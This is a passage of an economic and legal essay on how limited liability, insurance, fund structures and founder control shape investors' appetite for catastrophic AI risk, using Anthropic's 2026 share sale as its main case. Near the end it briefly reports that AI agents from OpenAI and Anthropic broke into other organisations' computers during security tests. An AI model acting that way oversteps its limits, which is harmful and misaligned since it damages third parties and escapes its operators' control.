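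An insurer may file an AI exclusion before using it, and Hunton, a law firm, describes the rollout of these exclusions so far as limited. If they became common, they would also remove cover from hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI models, whose insurers might otherwise have paid some of the victims. A law could make developers buy more insurance, but that alone would not give insurers more capital.

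### Comparison with past disasters

NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, did more than $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate reported in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018). Anthropic could pay that much many times over. It also has more cash than the roughly $65 billion that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP (*BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*, Reuters, 2018). But BP could spread its payments over many years because it kept selling oil. A developer might not be able to do that if a government ordered it to switch off its models.

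A pandemic could cost far more. Cutler and Summers, in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, assuming the country largely contained it by autumn 2021. That is about 70 times Anthropic's cash. If someone used an AI model to start an epidemic one-tenth as costly, and the developer were liable for all the damage, it would owe $1.6 trillion. Even if Anthropic paid $230 billion, its owners would have to pay almost $1.4 trillion to cover the rest.

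It isn't clear that the owners could cover the shortfall. The seven founders hold about 10 per cent of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the price of the November sale, according to The Paypers, but those shares would be worthless after such a disaster, so only their other property could help. Amazon holds 14.7 per cent and Google 13.7 per cent, Asianet Newsable reports. Both have enormous businesses outside Anthropic, but they have also invested heavily in AI, so an accident that damaged the whole industry would reduce their wealth just when the victims needed it. The middle range could therefore shrink from both ends, as suppliers took some of the company's money and the owners became poorer.

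The damages a court awarded might also be much smaller than the cost of the disaster. Almost half of Cutler and Summers' estimate is lost economic output, and American courts often refuse to award damages for financial losses to people who suffered no injury or property damage. The victims might also struggle to prove that the attacker could not have succeeded without the model. A disaster costing trillions could thus leave the developer owing only billions, or nothing, in which case shareholder liability would add nothing however rich the owners were. But a court might also award punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer by making it pay for more than the harm it did.

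Insurers try to estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the US government's terrorism insurance programme asks them every year what they would lose in imagined attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta or a cyberattack that disables several cloud platforms. Their estimates depend on the details of each scenario and do not show how likely it is. New AI models could make cyberattacks easier, so actuaries may have to reconsider how often they assume such attacks will happen, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose PC Industry's Glass Jaw?*.

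The cost of an AI disaster is much more uncertain than the amount Anthropic could pay. Victims of a $500 billion accident might collect between about $144 billion and $230 billion, depending on the suppliers' claims, so the high figure is less than twice the low one. The estimated cost of the pandemic is almost 250 times that of the oil spill, and nobody knows which is the better guide to an AI disaster.

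## What a diversified investor stands to lose

Suppose an AI developer has a 1 per cent chance of becoming worthless within a year. One investor with $1 million puts $900,000 into it. A second investor, also with $1 million, is diversified, meaning that their money is spread over so many holdings that the failure of any one costs them little. They put $5,000 into the developer and $5,000 into each of 199 other companies. If the developer becomes worthless, the first investor loses 90 per cent of their money and the diversified investor loses 0.5 per cent.

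Economists often assume that each halving of someone's wealth hurts equally, whether from $1 million to $500,000 or from $500,000 to $250,000. On that assumption, the concentrated investor needs about 2.6 per cent of extra return to accept the risk. The diversified investor needs about 1.01 per cent, which is almost exactly the average loss, and is therefore close to risk neutral about any single company.

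Limited liability makes it much safer to own a little of everything. If the developer is worth $500 billion, a $5,000 stake is one hundred-millionth of it. If a disaster left $4.5 trillion in damages unpaid and shareholders had to cover the shortfall in proportion to their stakes, the investor would owe $45,000 on top of losing the stake. If victims could collect the whole shortfall from any one shareholder, they could take the investor's entire $1 million. Under present law, the investor loses $5,000 and has little reason to find out how the developer tests its models.

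The cap also applies to each company separately. Suppose a fund puts $1 billion into each of ten start-ups. Nine succeed, and the fund's stakes in them grow to $45 billion in total. The tenth causes $50 billion of harm and has nothing left. If a single company had run all ten businesses, the victims could have claimed against the nine successful ones. Because the companies are separate, the fund loses only the $1 billion it put into the tenth and keeps the $45 billion.

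Limited liability can help frightened investors take worthwhile risks, as Simkovic accepts, but diversified investors have little of this fear left to overcome.

In *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities*, Armour and Gordon (2012) give three conditions under which managers who maximise the share price also serve society. The market must price shares accurately, investors must be able to diversify away the risks of a company's projects, and the law must make the company bear the costs it imposes on others. The last condition fails for a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Because they are diversified, investors are then comfortable with a risk that the public partly bears.

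### What an owner of the whole market would lose

A fund that holds every listed company also owns shares in the banks, airlines and manufacturers that an AI disaster might damage. It can therefore lose far more than its stake in the developer, even though it owes the victims nothing.

Let an investor own a fraction a of the developer and a fraction b of every other listed company. The developer is considering a risky step, such as releasing a model early, that would add G to its value. With probability p the step causes a disaster that destroys the developer's value, V, and does H of harm to everyone else. A fraction φ of that harm falls on other listed companies. If the investor is risk neutral, the step is attractive when

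aG > p(aV + bφH).

Dividing by a shows how large the gain must be:

G > p(V + (b/a)φH).

If V is $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in November, H is $10 trillion, φ is 0.3 and p is 1 per cent, someone who owns only the developer approves of the step when it gains more than $15 billion. An investor with equal shares in everything needs a gain of more than $45 billion, because the disaster would also cost the other companies $3 trillion. The step benefits society only if it gains more than $115 billion. The developer's founders would approve of a step worth $30 billion, but an owner of the whole market would not. Both would approve of a step worth $80 billion, even though it would be bad for society.

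| Investor | Share of the developer | Share of other listed companies | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with no other shares | 1% | none | $15 billion |
| Fund specialising in AI | 1% | 0.1% | $18 billion |
| Owner of the whole market | 1% | 1% | $45 billion |
| Broad fund with a smaller stake in the developer | 1% | 5% | $165 billion |

The last investor is more cautious than society would want, because it bears much of the damage and receives little of the profit. Index funds could be in this position if founders and early backers held most of the developer's shares and the funds could buy only a few.

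These figures assume that the disaster destroys V and that victims receive none of it. If victims collected the full $1.5 trillion in damages, society would lose only the $10 trillion of harm, and its threshold would fall to $100 billion. If 30 per cent of the damages went to other listed companies, the whole-market owner would recover part of the payment through them, and its threshold would fall to $40.5 billion. The founder's threshold would stay at $15 billion.

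Doubling the outside harm to $20 trillion also leaves the founder's threshold at $15 billion, but it raises the whole-market owner's to $75 billion and society's to $215 billion. Broad ownership therefore restores some of the concern about very large accidents that limited liability removes.

How much it restores depends on φ, which nobody knows. A cyberattack that stopped factories and payment systems could do a large part of its damage to listed companies. An epidemic that mainly killed retired people could be far worse and still leave most corporate profits intact. If φ were 0.05, the whole-market owner would need only $20 billion, not much more than the founder. Even with φ at 0.3, the disaster might not frighten such an owner very much, because it would cost 3 per cent of the portfolio if all listed companies together were worth $150 trillion.

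An investor who owns the whole market should also count the step's effect on other companies' profits. Suppose the developer would gain $60 billion, but half of that would come from customers who left other listed developers. The investor would gain only $30 billion overall and would prefer the developer not to race. If the developer would instead gain $30 billion and its listed customers another $20 billion, the investor would approve, although the $50 billion total is less than half of what society would need to justify the step.

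A cloud company that invests in a developer has a mixture of these interests. Amazon, for example, owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic. If the disaster would also take $200 billion off the value of Amazon's own businesses, Anthropic would need to gain about $29 billion for the step to be worthwhile to Amazon. But if the step also brought Amazon $2 billion of extra profit on the computing it sells to Anthropic, the required gain would fall back to $15 billion.

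### Whether broad owners restrain companies

Legal scholars have argued about this opposing effect for over a decade, mainly with banks and oil companies in mind. Armour and Gordon (2013), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, start from the 2008 financial crisis. When a very large bank fails, it damages the wider economy in ways that tort law does not make it pay for, and much of the damage falls on other companies that its shareholders hold. Diversified shareholders should therefore want such a bank to take less risk than its managers or controllers want. American courts normally refuse to second-guess directors' honest business decisions. Armour and Gordon think this restraint is sensible for most companies but leads to excessive risk-taking at systemically important banks, and they propose making directors and officers liable. Their proposal suggests that they do not expect diversified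 shareholders to restrain the banks on their own.

Others have more confidence in shareholders. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2019) argues that monitoring a single company can be worthwhile for diversified investors because of the company's effects on the rest of their portfolios, and that they may sometimes steer it away from maximising its own profit. The traditional view is that such investors are "rationally reticent" because monitoring any one company isn't worth their while. Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, expects investors who own the whole market to resist even large companies that impose costs on others, though he excludes hedge funds and other undiversified institutions.

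In the later *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) draws the same conclusion from portfolio theory. Diversification protects investors against one company's bad year, but not against a risk that affects the whole market. Gordon therefore argues that index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list rather than picking winners, should use their influence to reduce market-wide risks. A large AI disaster would be such a risk if it affected enough of the companies in the index.

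In *Systematic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock examine cases where a company would have to sacrifice its own value to benefit diversified shareholders' other holdings, and argue that company law expects directors to look after their own company. Gordon (2023) replies that the law already lets directors favour one group of shareholders. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends and spent its portion on oil exploration that the subsidiary could have done itself. The court allowed this because every shareholder received the same dividend per share. Gordon asks why directors who may accommodate a controlling shareholder in this way may not do the same for diversified shareholders.

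In the same case, the court treated Sinclair's breach of a contract at the subsidiary's expense differently, because Sinclair gained something from the breach that the other shareholders did not. The precedent therefore helps most when restraint costs all of a developer's shareholders equally. But an undiversified founder could still complain that only the diversified shareholders get anything in return. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) takes the position in its title that directors may consider such outside effects but need not, so a developer's directors may choose restraint for that reason but don't have to.

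*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) raises the strongest practical objections, in the context of climate change. Most companies, including most carbon emitters, are private or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds cannot direct them. The funds also bear only a fraction of the social cost, like the fraction φ in the calculation above. And a single manager runs dozens of funds whose interests conflict.

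The AI example produces this last conflict if one manager runs both the specialist AI fund and the whole-market fund in the table. A step worth $30 billion to the developer benefits the AI fund's clients and harms the other fund's clients, yet the manager owes a duty to both. Tallarita's *Fiduciary Deadlock* uses a hypothetical cut in ExxonMobil's emissions to show that the duties company managers owe their shareholders, and those controlling shareholders owe minority shareholders, can conflict as well. He concludes that the only way to avoid these conflicts is to give up the central idea of managing each company for the sake of the portfolio.

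The manager's incentive is also weak. Suppose it manages 8 per cent of all listed shares and charges clients 0.05 per cent a year. The risk to the other listed companies costs those clients $2.4 billion on average, but costs the manager only about $1.2 million a year in fees. Pressing a developer to slow down would take staff and might offend a company whose business the manager wants. It would also achieve little if a rival went ahead instead. An investor with broad holdings could press several listed developers at once, but it has no votes in private or state-backed ones.

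Enriques and Romano would limit the idea to "central" companies, those that could set off a catastrophe such as a financial crisis. Company law would give diversified shareholders more influence at those companies and keep every other company focused on its own value. A frontier developer seems a natural candidate. But the proposal would not make these shareholders bear the harm that falls outside their portfolios. At best, it would raise the developer's threshold in the example from $15 billion towards $45 billion.

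### Extinction

An investor who owns the whole market restrains an AI developer to protect the other companies it owns, and human extinction would leave none of them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that shares and bonds would both return minus 100 per cent. Because extinction would spare no company, its risk would not show up as a difference between companies' share prices, as the risk of a lesser disaster can. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that the shares of American companies with headquarters more exposed to the missiles fell further than others.

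In standard theory, the price of an asset is E[MY], the average of its future payment Y multiplied by M, which measures how much investors value a dollar in each possible future. After extinction nobody values a dollar, so M is zero. If the chance of extinction before the payment date is q, the price becomes

(1 − q) × E[MY | survival].

Suppose an AI company's promise to pay next year would sell for $100 if extinction were impossible, and a supermarket's for $50. A 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces the prices to $90 and $45. The AI company's promise still costs twice as much, so the risk gives an investor no reason to swap one for the other. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect if they survive.

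Shares are more complicated because companies pay dividends over many years. Suppose a slow-growing company sells for 20 times its dividend and a fast-growing one for 50 times. A constant 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction would reduce these multiples to about 17 and 33 if nothing else changed. But ordinary changes in interest rates or growth forecasts can reduce them just as much, so an observer could not tell from the lower prices what investors feared.

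Investors may still care about extinction because they would die too. Limited liability does not protect them from death, so it cannot explain why they would accept the risk. Suppose an investor would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. The investor would still consider it worthwhile to take a step that creates this risk for everyone but makes them $1 million. If the other eight billion people would each pay $10,000 to avoid the risk, the harm to them is $80 trillion, which the investor ignores with or without limited liability.

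### What interest rates can reveal

The general level of interest rates might respond to fear of extinction even though relative prices do not. People who doubt that they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. Chow and colleagues use a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here ρ is people's preference for having money sooner, which rises with the chance of death, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 1 per cent gives an interest rate of 2 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to the rate, as would one extra point of growth. A rise in interest rates therefore would not show whether investors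 expected faster growth or extinction.

There is some evidence that people save in this way. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In the forum post behind the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year interest rates were low. They inferred that either powerful AI was far off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

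Later work makes the signal harder to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI keeps creating new things to buy, people may go on wanting extra money however rich they become. Growth would then not raise rates, though extinction risk still would. Uncertainty lowers rates, because nervous people save more. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that rates could rise even without fear of extinction, because households may compete to own wealth when the technology arrives, since their wealth would determine how much automated labour they control.

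Andrews and Farboodi studied bond markets around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If each impressive model had made investors more afraid of extinction, one would expect yields to have risen.

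In the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.098 percentage points. Thirty lasting reductions of that size would lower it by almost three points, which is hard to believe unless investors initially thought such an outcome was very close. The same model can instead attribute the fall in yields to slightly lower expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations that fit faster growth, such as AI enriching wealthy households that save more, or making government bonds safer by improving public finances. They say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Any explanation would also have to fit Björkegren's finding, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of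 models that anyone can download.

Bond prices therefore show that investors react to AI news, but not how likely they think extinction is.

### AI shares as a hedge

Some investors may buy AI shares as insurance against AI. Someone who expects to lose a job to it, for example, could buy shares in the companies that would profit. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50 per cent larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's spending falls by a quarter. After the leap, AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends grow by 20 per cent. Because AI shares pay most when the household most needs money, the household will pay extra for them beforehand.

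With a 1 per cent yearly chance of the leap and no chance of extinction, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If one leap in five causes extinction, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The premium on AI shares shrinks because they provide no insurance if the leap causes extinction. The risk of extinction can therefore affect relative prices indirectly, if extinction would mostly happen in the futures where AI companies would otherwise have done best.

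Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface, and AI agents wrote nearly all the rest. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, that households unable to hedge may prefer to block AI development, is incorrect as stated. The share-price results do not rely on that proposition, but they use invented probabilities. The paper also compares the technology-heavy NASDAQ index with the wider market, and the pattern fits the model. High expectations for technology companies' profits would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that investors buy AI shares as insurance.

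If people buy AI shares as insurance against losing work to AI, developers can raise money more cheaply. But the shares would be poor insurance against an AI accident, because a developer that caused one could become worthless, and its rivals might lose value too if governments restricted the whole industry. An investor worried about both job loss and an accident would have to judge which was more likely before deciding whether to buy or avoid the shares.

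## How investors' appetite for risk reaches an AI developer

An investor who cares little about a disaster makes one more likely only if they change what the developer does. Shareholders can vote, choose directors and refuse to supply more money. Some also sell computing to the developer, on terms that can make it expensive to slow down. Founders and employees own shares too, so they may share the investors' attitude without being pressured by investors.

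### Venture funds

A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies. Most of its money comes from outside partners such as pension funds and university endowments. The fund's managers choose the companies and often sit on their boards. According to *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023), the managers usually receive a yearly fee of 2 per cent of the money committed, plus 20 per cent of the fund's profits. They do not have to pay a share of any losses.

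Venture capital returns are extremely uneven. In data from one investor in many venture funds, about 6 per cent of investments produced about 60 per cent of the returns, and the most successful funds had more losing investments than the others. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies. Nineteen fail and the last one returns 60 times the investment, or $3 billion. The fund makes a $2 billion profit, and its managers take $400 million of it. If one of the failed companies also left $5 billion of damages unpaid, the managers would still take $400 million.

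A founder usually has most of their wealth in one company, so they may prefer a safer plan. Broughman and Wansley argue that fund managers persuade founders to gamble, whereas the older theory was that managers mainly watch founders for laziness and waste. One method is preferred stock, which returns the fund's investment before the founder receives anything. In Broughman and Wansley's example, a company raises $20 million and chooses between two plans, each with four equally likely results.

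| Plan | Company's final value | Average value | Left after the fund recovers $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $12m, $20m, $25m or $75m | $33m | $0, $0, $5m or $55m |
| Risky | $0, $0, $50m or $150m | $50m | $0, $0, $30m or $130m |

If the fund held ordinary shares, the nervous founder in the model would choose the cautious plan. With preferred stock, the founder gets nothing in the two worst cases under either plan, so the cautious plan no longer protects the founder, who chooses the risky one.

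The fund can also make the gamble less frightening by buying some of the founder's shares early. In the example, a $2 million purchase leaves the founder's average payout at $30 million, but the added certainty is worth about $2.5 million to the founder. Funds may also let founders keep their jobs when a company struggles, or help them find new ones if it fails.

The table leaves out harm to outsiders. If the risky plan's two failures each did $200 million of harm to other people, the plan would do $100 million of harm on average to create a company worth $50 million. The payouts to the founder and the fund would not change. Broughman and Wansley warn in their conclusion that outsiders will bear some of these risks because companies will become judgment-proof, but they do not estimate how much.

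### Evidence that funds encourage risk

Broughman and Wansley cannot observe what fund managers tell founders in private, so they rely on public advice, lawsuits and patterns across companies. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who co-founded LinkedIn, tells fast-growing companies to "let fires burn", meaning they should neglect long-term dangers that do not yet threaten their survival. The chief executive of Zenefits, an insurance start-up, planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014, and recalls a venture investor on the board telling him to aim for five times as many. Zenefits also let people without licences sell insurance.

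In another case, the software company Good Technology was running out of cash, but the venture capitalists on its board held out for a lucrative stock market listing. One said he would not agree to sell for less than $1.5 billion. The company eventually sold for $425 million, of which ordinary shareholders received $40 million. A judge found some evidence that these directors' own interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary", but the case settled before trial.

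These examples make the theory plausible, but they do not show how often funds behave this way, and none involves an AI developer. Other evidence suggests that funds have become less able to control founders. Venture investors controlled 37.3 per cent of start-up boards after the first large funding round in 2002, but 10.1 per cent in 2017. Broughman and Wansley think funds give up control partly in exchange for bolder strategies, but accept that competition between funds for the best start-ups may explain some of the change.

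An investment can also be financially risky without endangering the public. A start-up that spent three years making its model safe before selling anything would be a very risky investment, but probably less dangerous than a rival that launched at once. Even Hoffman accepts that companies working in synthetic biology need tighter risk management.

The theory fits a new AI company better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic today. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures among OpenAI's backers, and Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures among Anthropic's. If a fund's early stake in a developer has grown to $3 billion while its other holdings are worth $100 million, its managers' profits depend on that developer surviving. The managers then have a strong reason to fear a disaster, but that reason does not grow with the harm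 to other people.

### Votes and boards

Investors in Anthropic have little power to impose their preferences by voting. The public's Class A shares carry one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company owned by the seven founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That percentage stays the same however many other shares Anthropic issues.

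The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. If the company that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. Even then, shareholders could take over the trust's seats only with the support of 85 per cent of all Class A shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

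The trust could restrain founders who took too many risks, but thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Thezvi also describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's safety decisions therefore seem to depend much more on its founders than on outside shareholders, although the founders own only about a tenth of the company.

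The other large developers also limit outside investors' power. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14 per cent of the shares but casts about 61 per cent of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026, The Business Times reports. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes at Alphabet through shares with ten votes each. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the business's directors, although it owned about a quarter of the shares.

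These arrangements protect founders from shareholder pressure, whether shareholders want them to move faster or take more care. But formal control has limits. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. The directors could not run the company without its staff, and Altman was back within five days.

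### Cloud companies as investors, suppliers and rivals

Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, have more ways to influence a developer than most investors do. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which ordinarily carry no votes but generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Both also sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with its models.

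Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into non-voting shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain, mainly because those shares had become more valuable. It has also offered Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers more computing power. The reported terms do not make the credit depend on Anthropic's safety testing, so it helps Anthropic grow whether or not the company is careful.

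Microsoft has similar interests in Anthropic and OpenAI, as both an investor and a supplier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia were expected to invest more than $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed tens of billions of dollars to Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show total costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, capefearadvisors notes, so Microsoft received about $17 billion as a supplier while bearing part of OpenAI's loss as a shareholder.

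An investor with other business interests may want a developer to slow down for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose Anthropic delays a model, which reduces its value by $30 billion. Google's 13.7 per cent stake loses about $4.1 billion in value, and Google loses another $3 billion in profit from selling Anthropic computing. But if customers who switch to Google's models add $10 billion to Google's value, Google still gains $2.9 billion from the delay. The public would be safer only if Google's models were less dangerous than the one Anthropic held back.

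If few customers switched, Google would prefer Anthropic to release the model. Google's shares carry no votes, so it could not use them to force a release, but Anthropic also depends on large cloud companies to reach customers. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in about 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to International Business Times. A partner could press for a release by threatening to promote its own models instead. It could also refuse to sell a model it thought unsafe, since an accident might harm its own customers. None of the reported terms requires Anthropic to meet a safety standard before it receives money or computing power.

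The contracts can affect safety decisions even if no partner makes a threat. Anthropic's computing bills for the year from 30 September average about $18 billion a quarter, and it must pay most of them whether or not it uses the capacity. If it held back a new model for three months, it would still owe most of that quarter's bills, though its older models would keep earning money and its researchers could use the spare computing. A developer that paid only for the computing it used could delay more cheaply.

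Anthropic's suppliers also took part in its November share sale. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, the buyers in the private part of the sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing. A supplier may accept a poor return on the shares if the money helps Anthropic buy more of the supplier's products, so these purchases are weak evidence of how the seven judge the risk of a disaster.

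### The supply and price of new money

Founders with most of the votes still cannot force anyone to buy new shares. Venture investors have the most power over a young start-up because they usually give it only enough money for 12 to 24 months. If they refuse to invest again, other investors may take that as a warning. So even a founder who controls the board may follow their advice.

Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Before its listing, it still held most of the money it had raised, so it could probably ignore unhappy investors for some time. But The Business Times calculates that its cash and the new money cover only about a quarter of its long-term commitments. Customers or investors will have to supply the rest.

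Limited liability can make new capital cheaper for an AI developer. Suppose a developer will be worth $1.3 trillion after raising $100 billion, so it sells 7.7 per cent of its shares. Now suppose shareholders had to cover any shortfall after a disaster, and each year there was a 0.1 per cent chance of a $4 trillion shortfall. This would cost them an average of $4 billion a year. If investors treat a permanent yearly cost as a loss of 20 times that amount today, the company would be worth $80 billion less and would have to sell about 8.2 per cent of its shares to raise the same money. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, the company would be worth $800 billion less and would have to sell 20 per cent.

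The cap on shareholders' losses has little effect on the price of capital if investors think disasters are very unlikely, but it gives developers a large subsidy if investors think disasters are fairly likely. A developer could spend that subsidy on more powerful models or on making its existing ones safer.

A higher cost of capital would make each developer more careful only if investors saw which precautions it took, judged how much they reduced the risk, and paid more for shares in safer companies. If investors charged every developer the same, they would shrink the industry without rewarding anyone for better testing.

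Investors may even value a developer less for being careful. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount its shares. According to The Business Times, Anthropic's prospectus warns that safety commitments could slow the company relative to its rivals.

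Competition for customers could have the same effect even if investors never complained. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow the most advanced AI development only if the whole industry did, and expects to lose to rivals if it does not use AI to improve its own models. Founders who want to be careful may still think they must keep up with competitors.

### Founders' and employees' own shares

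Founders make many of the important safety decisions, and most cannot spread their wealth as widely as their investors can. On Broughman and Wansley's account, this should make them more cautious with the company's survival. Existing shareholders offered 23.6 million shares in Anthropic's public sale, worth about $2 billion at the final price. Even if the founders had sold all of these, that would have been little more than 1 per cent of their roughly $150 billion holding.

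Anthropic's founders own shares that give them a strong financial reason to avoid ruining the company, but no extra reason to prevent accidents far larger than would ruin it. They may still want to prevent those accidents out of concern for other people, their reputations or their own lives. Shareholder liability would add less to the caution of a founder who already had these motives.

Employees who own shares in the company can have a financial reason to oppose a safety delay. If an engineer owns $5 million of shares, and a delay would lower the share price by 5 per cent but remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that makes the company worthless, the delay would cost the engineer $250,000 and save them $50,000 on average. The delay would look like a bad idea to the engineer unless they were very afraid of losing everything or cared about the accident's victims. Employees who can sell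 their shares before an accident have even less to lose from it.

### Investors' reactions to disclosed risks

Anthropic's public share sale offers the most direct evidence so far of how investors respond to warnings about catastrophic AI. CBS News reported that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still ordered about six times the shares available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed*.

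Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but set the price at $83. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed the day 17 per cent above the sale price. The day before trading began, a group of scientists had signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Enough investors were clearly willing to buy despite the warnings, but they were less enthusiastic than the number of orders suggests. The public sale covered only about 6 per cent of the company, and The Business Times reports that some investors who expected large allocations were reselling parts of them at a premium of 3 to 5 per cent. *Anthropic’s IPO* (MarketPulse, 2026) points out that investors can also reduce their orders before the final allocation, and cites a Reuters estimate that index funds might eventually need about $19 billion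 of the shares. Those funds would buy because Anthropic had joined an index, whatever their managers thought of the prospectus, and other investors could profit by buying first.

Investors' reported questions were mostly about the business. UA.News' *Anthropic's $64bn IPO six times oversubscribed*, which relays a Reuters report, says they were considering whether Anthropic could stay ahead of Google and extend its success beyond coding. Banks based their valuations on revenue of about $270 billion to $280 billion in 2028. One investor who had not placed an order forecast about 30 per cent less. Some investors were also unhappy with the company's limited answers to their questions.

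The sceptics gave similar reasons. An investor named Selby, who helps run Peter Thiel's family office, told Bloomberg Television that most of Anthropic's revenue was vulnerable to advances by rivals and that Chinese models were only about six months behind. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor who valued Anthropic at about $1.48 trillion, wanted a larger discount because of the founders' control. None of these reported objections concerned the damages Anthropic might owe after a disaster. Investors may have discussed such damages privately, or considered them too unlikely to mention.

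The share price cannot show whether investors allowed for a serious risk of disaster. They could have done so and still paid $83 because they expected enormous profits. A 1 per cent yearly chance that the company becomes worthless might reduce a fair price by about a sixth, but analysts' valuations differed by far more than that. The research firm New Constructs said Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of Damodaran's figure.

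Another possible test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Neither company had listed its shares, so there was no daily price to compare before and after the news. Amazon's and Google's share prices are a poor substitute. If news reduced Anthropic's value by 10 per cent from its May level of about $965 billion, Amazon's stake would lose about $14 billion, which is less than 0.6 per cent of Amazon's $2.5 trillion value. Amazon's shares could easily move that much on an ordinary day.

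Prices in funding rounds are less precise but more direct. The midpoint of Anthropic's planned price range in November valued its existing shares at $968 billion, almost exactly what private investors had valued the company at in May. Its revenue had grown considerably since then, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue. The agent incidents might have worried them, but quarterly revenue growth had also slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and expectations of tighter data centre regulation had recently caused AI shares to fall. The final sale price was 12 per cent above the midpoint. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the incidents had not deterred its potential investors either.

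No published study has isolated the effect of limited liability on investment in AI developers. Investors might buy because they can lose no more than what they paid for the shares. They might also think the developers will prevent a disaster, disbelieve the warnings, or expect a government to rescue a company it considers too important to fail. An investor who expects a disaster to kill everyone may see no point in avoiding the shares.

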